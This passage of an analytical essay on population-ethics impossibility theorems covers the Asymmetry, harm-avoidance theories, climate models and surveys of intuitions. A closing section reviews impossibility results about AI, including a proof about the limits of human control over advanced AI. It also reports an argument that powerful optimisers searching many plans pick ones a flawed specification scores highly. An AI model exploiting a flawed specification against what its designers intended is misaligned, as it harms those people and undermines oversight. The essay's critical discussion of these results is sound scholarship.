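| Option 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

1. Suppose first that only Options 1 and 3 are available. Option 1 harms nobody, since Ella is better off than under Option 3 and the others do not exist. By Harmless Permission it is permissible, so Option 3 is not required.
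2. Now add Option 2. Option 1 harms Ella, who could have had 1, but it harms nobody else, and Option 3 is worse for her still. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, Option 3 is still not required.
3. By No Dilemmas, at least one of the three options is permissible. Option 3 cannot be the only one, or it would be required. So Option 1 or Option 2 is permissible.
4. By Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition, Option 1 is impermissible.
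5. Option 2 leaves each of the *n* others 999 short, while the other two options harm only Ella, by 10 or 11. If *n* and the shortfall are large enough, Limit Permissible Harm makes Option 2 impermissible.

The last two steps contradict the third, so no theory can satisfy all five conditions.

The case is also a convenient test for particular theories. Two recent ones, by Teruji Thomas and Abelard Podgorski, compare options in pairs and let the welfare of happy people who exist under only one of the two offset some of that option's harm. On the simpler of Thomas's two theories, an option is permissible if it loses to no other. On Podgorski's, an option is impermissible only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Campbell and Kaczmarek examined both in the 2024 version of their paper, using other examples. In Ella's case the verdicts are:

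| Theory | Permissible options | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott | 1 | Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition |
| Horton | 1 and 3 | Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition |
| Thomas | 3 | Less-Improvable Life Acceptance |
| Podgorski | 2 and 3 | Limit Permissible Harm |

### Fixing the limit on harm

The fifth step of the proof does not follow from the condition as Campbell and Kaczmarek print it. In their formal statement, they first take a set of options and an option A in that set. They then state that there are two bounds, a number of people *i* and an amount of harm *j*, such that A is impermissible if it exceeds an alternative by more than both. Because the bounds come after the options, a defender can choose new ones for each choice. If there are a million others in Ella's case, he can set *i* at two million, which keeps Option 2 within the bound. He can do the same in any choice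 that involves finitely many people, so the condition never forbids anything.

The proof needs bounds that stay the same across choices. The following wording is not Campbell and Kaczmarek's, but it seems to be what they intended, and it makes the proof valid:

*There is a number of people* i *and an amount of harm* j*, the same for every choice, such that an option is impermissible if it harms over* i *more people than each alternative does, and harms each of them by over* j *more than any alternative harms anyone.*

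If both bounds are a million, for example, Ella's case can include two million other people, each of whom has 1 under Option 2 and two million under Option 3. The repaired condition applies only to an option that exceeds every alternative. Fixing only the bounds and keeping the rest of the printed wording would make an option impermissible if it exceeded even one alternative, however bad that alternative was in other ways.

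The repaired version assumes there is no highest possible level of welfare. If no life could be better than 1,000, a defender could set *j* at 1,000, and Option 2 would never exceed it. A critic would then have to propose a specific limit, perhaps that an option is impermissible if it harms a billion more people than any alternative, by 900 more each. This claim is stronger than saying that some limit exists, but it is not much harder to believe.

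### Ways out

A theorist could accept that every option in Ella's case is wrong. Campbell and Kaczmarek consider this the least promising response. In a genuine moral dilemma, they say, neither requirement seems to override the other, but here they think the strongest reason is clearly to avoid Option 1. Readers who think the strongest reason is to avoid Option 2 or 3 also think the conflict can be resolved. Calling the case a dilemma does not help much either, because the agent still has to act. A theory that ranks one option as least wrong must favor sacrificing Ella further for the others' benefit, leaving the others with their huge shortfalls, or making everyone miserable.

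Permitting Option 1 is hardly better. Critical-level theories recommend such options in some cases, but that implication is close to the Sadistic Conclusion, a common reason for rejecting those theories.

A harm-avoidance theorist might defend Option 1 on the grounds that Option 2 harms the others. But that harm is a reason to prefer Option 3, under which they would be better off, not Option 1, under which they would not exist. Thornley compares this to a case where you can give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11. Giving him £10 harms him in the technical sense, since he could have had more, but this is no reason to give him nothing.

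#### Permissions that create requirements

Less-Improvable Life Acceptance is harder to assess because there is a possible explanation of why it might fail. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which can only make an otherwise wrong act permissible. On Pummer's view, the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it.

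Suppose a permitting reason can also create a requirement indirectly, by cancelling the reason against one option but not the reason against another. When all three options are available, Option 1 harms Ella, which gives a requiring reason against it that nothing cancels. The reason against Option 3 is slightly stronger, but the others' happy lives cancel it. Option 3 could then be required, even though it is not required when Option 1 is the only alternative.

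Campbell and Kaczmarek reply with another case:

| | Georgia | Hank | Irving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Option 2 | 101 | −1,000 | does not exist |
| Option 3 | 100 | does not exist | 1,000 |

Options 1 and 3 both leave Georgia 1 short of what she could have had. Irving's happy life cancels the reason against Option 3 but not the reason against Option 1, so the agent would have to create Irving. Yet the two options differ only in that Irving exists under Option 3, and the Asymmetry is supposed to rule out any requirement to create a happy person when all else is equal. A defender could restrict the Asymmetry to choices between two options, but then the agent would have to create Irving just because an option that makes Hank miserable is available, which is very strange. Pummer denies that permitting reasons can create requirements, even indirectly.

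Thomas's theory violates the condition in a different way, sometimes with severe consequences. In an example from the 2024 version, George can have 100 alone, 101 alongside Jane at 0, or −100 alongside Jane at 202. The second option beats the first, because the first leaves George 1 worse off. The third beats the second, because Jane gains 202 and George loses only 201. The first does not beat the third, because Jane's happy life offsets George's loss of 200. Only the third option is unbeaten, so the theory requires it. If the second option were unavailable, the theory would permit the agent to leave George at 100.

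#### Priority for people who will exist anyway

The remaining possibility is to permit Option 2 no matter how many others there are or how much they lose. One could give absolute priority to preventing harm to people who, like Ella, exist whatever the agent does, as long as the others have good lives. Michael Otsuka has suggested a view like this. The others exist only under some options, and one could add that they suffer no real harm, since they have good lives and would not exist under Option 1.

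Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that the others' shortfall still matters. If an agent can create someone with a fantastic life, create her with a life barely worth living, or create nobody, choosing the second seems wrong, even though she has a good life and would not have existed under the third. They also apply the priority to a version of the Mere Addition Paradox:

| | Josie | *n* others |
|---|---|---|
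| Option 1 | 100 | do not exist |
| Option 2 | 101 | 1 each |
| Option 3 | 99 | 99 each |

Josie exists whatever happens, so giving her absolute priority requires choosing Option 2. That option gives her 2 more than Option 3 does, but leaves each of the others with 98 less. Campbell and Kaczmarek find this unacceptable even if there is only one other person.

This is a good argument against giving priority to everyone who will exist anyway, but it might not apply to a narrower priority. Suppose only preventing misery has absolute priority. Josie is never miserable, so the priority would not apply to her and the agent could choose Option 3. In Ella's case, the priority would still favour Option 2, the only option under which nobody is miserable.

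The narrower priority is probably the best response open to a harm-avoidance theorist, but it has serious drawbacks. The proof still works if Ella is only just miserable. Suppose she can be at −0.1 alone, at 0.1 alongside a million others at 0.1, or at −0.2 alongside a million others at 1,000. The agent must then leave the million others at 0.1 rather than 1,000 to make Ella 0.3 units better off. Limiting the priority to more serious misery would avoid this verdict, but the contradiction would remain for people whose misery is milder. An absolute priority would also let tiny risks dominate decisions, as Lexical Totalism does.

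### Harm that the agent only allows

Some of Campbell and Kaczmarek's results depend on counting harm that the agent merely allows. In Ross's case, Option 2 gives Bob 10 when he could have had 1,000, which usually means withholding a benefit. If only harm done by the agent counted, Option 2 would normally harm nobody, and a rule to minimise harm would not exclude it. McDermott's verdict on Ella's case would also change, since it depends on adding together harms done and harms allowed. For the same reason, Limit Permissible Harm would seldom exclude Option 2 in the proof.

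But counting only harm done would not rescue harm-avoidance theories. Suppose Ella is already ill, Option 1 is to leave her alone, and Option 2 is to cure her and create others with good lives. The agent does not cause Ella's illness, so Option 1 does no harm in the narrower sense. Harmless Permission therefore makes it permissible, while Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition makes it impermissible, so the two conditions contradict each other without Option 3 or the rest of the proof. A theorist could add a duty to help Ella when helping her burdens nobody, but then an act could be wrong without doing harm, which Harmless Permission rules out.

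### Giving up Harmless Permission

There may be independent reasons to reject Harmless Permission. Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin think that a person can suffer harm simply by being in a bad state, such as pain, even if no available option would have been better for her. On that view, Ella suffers harm under Option 1 even when the only alternative is Option 3.

But recognising this kind of harm does not block the proof, because Ella is in an even worse state under Option 3. The proof uses Harmless Permission only to show that Option 3 is not required when Option 1 is the only alternative. Any principle with the same implication will conflict with the other four conditions. Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that the Asymmetry has this implication however one explains it. If an agent need not create happy people when doing so makes nobody worse off, it is hard to see how she could be required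 to create them when doing so makes a miserable person worse off.

This extension is an argument, not part of the theorem, but it seems right. It applies, for example, to Aaron, who explains the Asymmetry without relying on harm. He holds that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good. Option 3 makes Ella's life worse, and its only advantage is the happiness of the others, so his view gives the agent no reason to choose it over Option 1.

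Anyone who keeps the other four conditions must therefore accept that the agent can be required to lower Ella from −9 to −10 so that strangers who would otherwise never exist can have wonderful lives. Campbell and Kaczmarek are willing to give up the Asymmetry. People who find it compelling may prefer to give up Limit Permissible Harm, since Option 2 at least gives everyone a good life.

In 2024 Campbell and Kaczmarek used an earlier form of the theorem against climate anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong because the resulting emissions harm other people. They argued that its defenders rely on avoiding harm and overlook a possible reason to create people with good lives. If there is such a reason, one must weigh it against the damage from emissions. The theorem does not show how strong the reason is, so the damage could still outweigh it.

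### Thornley's dilemma

Campbell and Kaczmarek set aside choices between creating one person and creating a different one. Thornley uses such choices to argue against one half of the Asymmetry, the claim that we may, but need not, create happy people when all else is equal. He calls any view that includes this claim person-affecting. Suppose an agent must create either Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at welfare level 100. Narrow person-affecting views permit either choice because neither harms anyone, while wide ones require the agent to create Bobby.

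Many philosophers, including David Boonin, now accept the narrow verdict. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg objects that Boonin's argument for it would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone else whose life would be very good.

Thornley's objection to narrow views adds an option:

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | does not exist |
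| Option 2 | does not exist | 100 |
| Option 3 | 10 | 10 |

If Option 1 remains permissible, the agent may leave Amy at 1 when the agent could have given both people lives better than 1. If Option 3 is permissible, the agent may lower Bobby from 100 to 10 merely to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even a utilitarian who counts only total welfare would forbid that, since the total falls from 100 to 20.

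If only Option 2 is permissible, adding Option 3 makes Option 1 wrong, even though Option 3 is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. By contrast, in Parfit's example of the child with a mild disability, the new option is permissible and better for the same child. Here, the fact that Amy could have had 10 is a reason to give her 10, not to create Bobby instead.

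Wide views avoid this problem by forbidding Option 1 from the start. They have trouble when the agent makes two decisions in succession. Suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy at 1, and pulling a second lever prevents Bobby from coming into existence at 100. If someone has tied the levers together, the agent must pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both. Now suppose the levers are separate, and she decides about Amy first and Bobby afterwards. Three claims seem plausible:

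- It makes no moral difference whether the levers are tied together.
- She may pull the first lever.
- Whether she may pull the second does not depend on whether she pulled the first.

Together with the wide verdict, these claims imply that she may never pull the second lever. She must therefore create Bobby, which contradicts the view that creating happy people is optional.

Rejecting the first claim permits her to do in two steps what she may not do in one. A defender could reply that untying the levers adds two options, creating both people and creating neither. But a parent who could have a worse-off child now or a better-off child later often has those options too, and wide views are supposed to get that case right. Rejecting the second claim makes it wrong to create Amy, even with a life at 99, whenever there will be a later chance to create someone happier.

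Rejecting the third implies that someone could be required to have a happier second child, Bobby, all else being equal, only because she had already had Amy. This looks more defensible at first because promises and debts also make present duties depend on past acts, but people owe promises and debts to somebody. By the time of the second decision, Amy's welfare is settled, and Bobby's life would be equally good whatever the agent did before, so it is hard to see to whom she would owe this duty.

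## Whether the theorems matter for real decisions

The conditions in an impossibility theorem have to hold in every conceivable case, but a planner or a machine faces only some of those cases, and a rule could meet all the conditions in every case that comes up. The example for Arrhenius's second theorem compared a thousand people with excellent lives to a million whose lives are barely good, and no government has had to make a choice like that. Eckersley thought that bureaucracies and their software already face the same tensions, but only examining actual decisions can settle whether they do.

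One can check whether any rule satisfies the theorems' conditions over all the options a planner really faces. One can also check whether the leading theories recommend the same option, in which case the planner doesn't need to know which theory is right. Theories may disagree sharply even when some rule satisfies all the conditions, as seems to happen in climate policy.

### Carbon prices and population

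The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has suggested that the choice between total and average wellbeing makes a great difference to climate policy. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, tested this with DICE, a model of the world economy and climate built by the economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, cutting emissions costs people now and spares later people from damage. The model finds the carbon price over time that maximises

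*W* = Σ *L*<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (1 + *ρ*)<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of people alive in period *t*, *u*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the welfare of someone with that period's average consumption, and *ρ* is a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year. This is the total version. The average version leaves out *L*<sub>*t*</sub>. Scovronick and colleagues ran both with the United Nations' low, medium and high population projections.

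| | Total version | Average version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best 2025 carbon price if population follows the high projection instead of the low one | 85% | 5% |
| Value of the high projection (medium = 100) | 192.3 | 99.5 |
| Value of the low projection (medium = 100) | 40.4 | 100.6 |

In the total version, switching from the low to the high population projection brings full decarbonisation forward by more than half a century. This changes policy about as much as cutting the discount rate from 1.5 to 0.1 percent, a choice that climate economists have argued about for years. In the average version, the switch hardly changes policy at first, but carbon prices under the two projections diverge later as the larger population's extra emissions build up.

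The 85 and 5 percent figures in the first row reflect a disagreement about how to weigh periods against each other, rather than strictly one between total and average utilitarianism. Arrhenius's conditions about populations of different sizes play no part in it. If the population is the same under every policy, dividing total welfare by the number of people cannot change which policy is best. Scovronick and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that dividing the discounted total by the discounted population would give the same carbon prices as the total version. Their average version differs because it counts each period's average once, however many people live in that period. If population grows by 1 percent a year, average welfare a century from now has 0.61 times the weight of average welfare today in the total version, and 0.23 times in the average version.

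The other two rows do compare different populations, and the choice of theory reverses their ranking. A smaller population is slightly better on the average version and much worse on the total version. Scovronick and colleagues point out that writers on climate often recommend slowing population growth, while the leading models use a total objective that counts heavily against it. The size of that penalty depends on the income above which an extra life counts as an improvement, which DICE sets at $3,775 per person a year. Raising that level above what future people will have would make the smaller population better on the total version too.

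The two rankings of the three projections disagree, but neither breaks any condition of Arrhenius's second theorem. The average version ranks the smaller population higher, but Dominance Addition does not apply because the larger population is slightly worse off on average. Quality does not apply either, because choosing among these projections never means trading excellent lives for barely good ones. A planner still has to decide how much extra people count, but can keep all four conditions whatever they decide.

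The DICE model leaves out some of what makes climate change an ethical problem about population. Its populations follow fixed projections, so warming cannot change how many people are born or die, and its damage function has no tipping points. It therefore cannot test the philosopher John Broome's worry that a small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm from climate change, and that the loss of future people may be a large part of why a catastrophe would be bad. The main version also treats the world as one region, although a version with twelve regions gave similar results.

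### When the theories agree

In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) suggest that the choice of theory may matter less than Broome fears. They drew a stylised graph, without running a model of their own, in which both total and average welfare rise until the economy has decarbonised completely. Stopping at 90 percent is much worse than going all the way on the total view, but only slightly worse on the average view. This difference doesn't matter if 100 percent is available, but it does matter to a politician who must give up some decarbonisation to get a health bill passed.

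Arrhenius and colleagues give a more realistic example, a programme that educates young women in poor countries. The women live better lives and choose to have fewer children, which slows warming and improves later lives. The example also stipulates that, in the long run, the reduced threat from climate change adds more good lives than the lower birth rate subtracts. The total view, the average view and a view based only on how the worst-off fare then all favour the programme.

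The result depends mostly on that stipulation. In DICE, where a milder climate cannot add any lives, moving from the medium to the low projection cuts total value by about 60 percent. Whether the theories agree about such a programme therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk of a disaster that would prevent many future births. Neither paper estimates that reduction.

### Limits on population size

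Arrhenius and colleagues also propose restricting the conditions to populations below some enormous limit, such as 10<sup>80</sup> people, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. Some rules multiply average welfare by a function *g* of the number of people. If *g*(*n*) = *n*, the rule is total utilitarianism, and if *g* is constant, it is average utilitarianism. If *g*(*n*) equals *n* up to the limit and levels off beyond it, the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the value of a population of barely good lives can no longer grow without bound. This last rule also satisfies restricted versions of the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, so those versions are consistent.

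The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only through how it treats populations above its limit, which nobody will ever have to consider. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>58</sup>, Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated lives the energy in the universe could support, and an excellent life is worth a hundred barely good ones. Then for any population of excellent lives smaller than 10<sup>56</sup>, the rule prefers some population within the limit whose lives are all barely good. Arrhenius and colleagues recognise this and expect that new impossibility theorems may hold below the limit. People troubled by the original conclusion will probably find this version just as bad.

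A much lower limit on population size would help more. Several conditions require only that *some* number of people be enough, and a planner can accept them while thinking that the number is very large. Suppose it takes ten billion excellent lives, the figure in Parfit's original statement, to outweigh any number of barely good ones. If the other proportions in the example stay the same, the proof then has to include populations of ten trillion. Populations that large will never come up for someone comparing the UN's projections, but they might for someone writing the objective for a machine that could settle other planets.

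In an appendix, Arrhenius and colleagues argue that this escape fails for anyone who thinks *g* should be infinitely smooth, since a smooth function that is a straight line up to the limit must continue as a straight line. This is a mistake, because the slope of *g* can be exactly 1 up to the limit, fall smoothly to 0 by twice the limit and stay there, with every derivative continuous. Their argument needs *g* to be analytic, a stronger property under which a function's values on any short stretch determine its values everywhere, and it is hard to see why ethics should require *g* to have that property.

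### Whose conditions are they?

The conditions get their authority from seeming right, so it matters how reliable such judgements are. Baron (1995), in *Blind justice*, studied judgements about harm to groups by giving people hypothetical decisions:

- **Farmers:** A change would raise one group's income and lower another's. Subjects declined to impose a loss by acting even though they judged it smaller than the loss they would impose by doing nothing.
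- **AIDS patients:** A change would raise the cure rate in one group by more than it lowered the rate in another. Some subjects refused it, even when nobody could know which group a patient belonged to.
- **Vaccine:** A vaccine would reduce overall mortality in one group but increase deaths from side effects in another. Some subjects resisted it, again even when nobody could know who belonged to which group.

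An invented example shows the role of ignorance. Suppose a disease kills 20 people in each of two groups of 10,000. A vaccine would lower deaths to 5 in the first group and raise them to 25 in the second. If nobody can tell the groups apart, the vaccine cuts each person's risk of death from 20 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. Everyone then has a reason to want the vaccine, but a rule against raising deaths in any group forbids it.

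Baron concludes that some people apply a do-no-harm principle to groups without apparently understanding how its consequences could justify it. Non-consequentialists will answer that the principle needs no such justification, but the subjects who refused the vaccine were following a stricter rule than many non-consequentialists would defend. Unruh's version of the constraint permits the vaccine because the vaccine raises nobody's risk. The stricter rule is also hard to apply consistently. Any vaccine with a fatal side effect raises deaths among the people who would react badly to it, so if they count as a group, the rule forbids nearly every vaccine. These judgements were about imaginary cases and only some subjects made them, so they do not show that most people's views about harm are confused. They are still a good reason to be cautious about any condition that protects groups as such.

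There is less evidence about populations. Arrhenius and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Dean Spears in which only a minority of respondents endorsed the Procreation Asymmetry, which philosophers often present as something most people believe. The answers gave some support to weaker ideas, such as giving extra weight to suffering or leaving procreation to parents. If that finding holds up, Campbell and Kaczmarek's theorem conflicts with a view that is less common outside philosophy than they suppose, though this would not make their proof less valid.

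Surveys could also show that each condition is popular even though nobody accepts all of them. Suppose a theorem has five conditions and 80 percent of people accept each one. If an entirely different 20 percent reject each condition, then everyone rejects exactly one, and nobody's beliefs are inconsistent. But a government that tried to follow the majority on each condition would have to satisfy all five, which is impossible. So popularity matters a good deal to an institution that wants its rule to reflect public opinion, but less to someone asking which conditions are true, since most people have never thought about populations of ten trillion and have no particular reason to be right about them.

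### The 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

Experts' judgements differ too. According to CPLB's *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), Zuber, Budolfson and their co-authors also agreed that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be a central goal of research in population ethics. They left open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour. According to the forum post *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, some signatories think the conclusion is true, while others are unsure but would not mind much if it were.

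Budolfson and Spears have argued elsewhere that all the usual theories imply some form of the conclusion when people are added to an existing population. For example, suppose a thousand people live at −100. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −98, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to 0, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the barely good lives higher. Budolfson and Spears infer that avoiding the conclusion cannot be a reasonable requirement. Arrhenius accepts the mathematics and thinks that a condition strict enough to exclude all these cases is too strong, but he sees this as no reason to drop the weaker requirement that Parfit had in mind. His position seems more careful, since every familiar theory may fail the test because the theories are wrong, not because the test is unfair.

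Some readers objected that the statement offered no new arguments, and others replied that researchers may need reminding of arguments they have neglected. The signatories' different reasons give the statement some strength, since one good reason would be enough to make it correct. But a reader who finds none of the reasons convincing has little reason to defer to the signatories. The statement also does not resolve the impossibility theorems, since Arrhenius's sixth does not require a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

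### Hidden assumptions in results about AI

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results and conjectures that bear on AI and sorts them by the source of the limit: proof, learning from data, telling apart causes that produce the same data, computing power, or a trade-off between goals. The theorems of Arrow, Arrhenius, Eckersley and the fairness researchers are in the last group. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider such results the most prudent basis for long-term AI safety research, but they found that some don't apply widely because they are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions.

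One example is Yampolskiy's own proof that people cannot fully control an advanced AI. It concerns control by orders that the machine carries out literally and relies on self-referential orders, much like an order to disobey. The survey points out that the same proof applies to controlling human beings, or even oneself. It therefore gives no special reason to fear machines. Another result is that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. This result treats an explanation as a mathematical proof, which is not what a patient wants from a doctor. A third shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will harm people, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program won't. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can guarantee safety with certainty, although probabilistic guarantees remain possible.

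*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that every impossibility result about AI include a condition, computable from a system's parameters, that determines when the limit applies, and an estimate of the loss from violating that condition. If systems violate the condition without that loss, researchers should revise the condition. The algebra behind the fairness theorems comes close to this standard because it gives the size of the unavoidable difference between groups for any base rates. The population theorems are far from meeting it because a planner can't calculate anything from a condition that "some number" of people is enough.

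### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that no system can contain a complete specification of harm, whatever rules or data its designers use. Let *O* be the true standard that classifies situations as harmful or harmless, and let *S* be the information in the system's specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain one is about the right classification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if the standard is external to the system, then

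*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*).

In the proof sketch, *O* contains information that is not in *S* because *O* is external. But a complete specification would determine *O* entirely, which is a contradiction.

Almost all of the conclusion is already assumed in the first step. By definition, *I*(*O*; *S*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *S*), where the last term is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once one knows the specification *S*. Assuming that *O* contains information missing from *S* means assuming that this term is above zero, which is what the theorem concludes.

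If "external" means only that the standard comes from somewhere else, the first step is false. Suppose a regulator decides that tap water is harmful above 60°C, and a designer copies the rule into a boiler's controller. If half of all cases are above 60°C, the entropy is 1 bit, and the specification supplies the whole bit. The specification is therefore complete even though the standard is external. The theorem needs a separate argument that harm in general, unlike harm from hot tap water, cannot be completely specified.

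Young tries to supply one from the ambiguity of the word "harm". In a hospital, treating five patients with moderate injuries may leave one severely injured patient without care, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. Young infers from this ambiguity that *H*(*O*) is above zero, and from that alone that a gap must remain. The boiler is a counterexample, since its entropy is also above zero. Young also proposes to measure *H*(*O*) by how much people disagree, which is a different quantity. Even if everyone agreed about the boiler, its entropy would still be 1 bit. If people disagree about the hospital because no single standard is correct, there is nothing definite to specify, which is closer to Arrow's problem than to a shortage of information. Young concedes that critics could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

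Designers may still be unable to specify harm fully, for more ordinary reasons. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) mentions a conjecture that many tasks would need formal specifications of more than a million lines of code. The European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and is far from formal. This difficulty is a matter of degree, and designers can reduce it by giving a system a narrower task.

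An incomplete specification is also not necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, and that the test is whether optimising the specified criterion could lead to behaviour that violates what people intended. Suppose a specification misjudges one plan in a million. A system that picks among ten ordinary plans will probably never consider a misjudged one, but a system that searches a billion plans for the highest score will consider about a thousand. If the error gives harmful plans very high scores, the system will tend to choose one. The same applies to the population theorems, whose proofs are built from extreme cases. A planner compares the few futures that other people have proposed, but a powerful optimiser looks for extreme ones.
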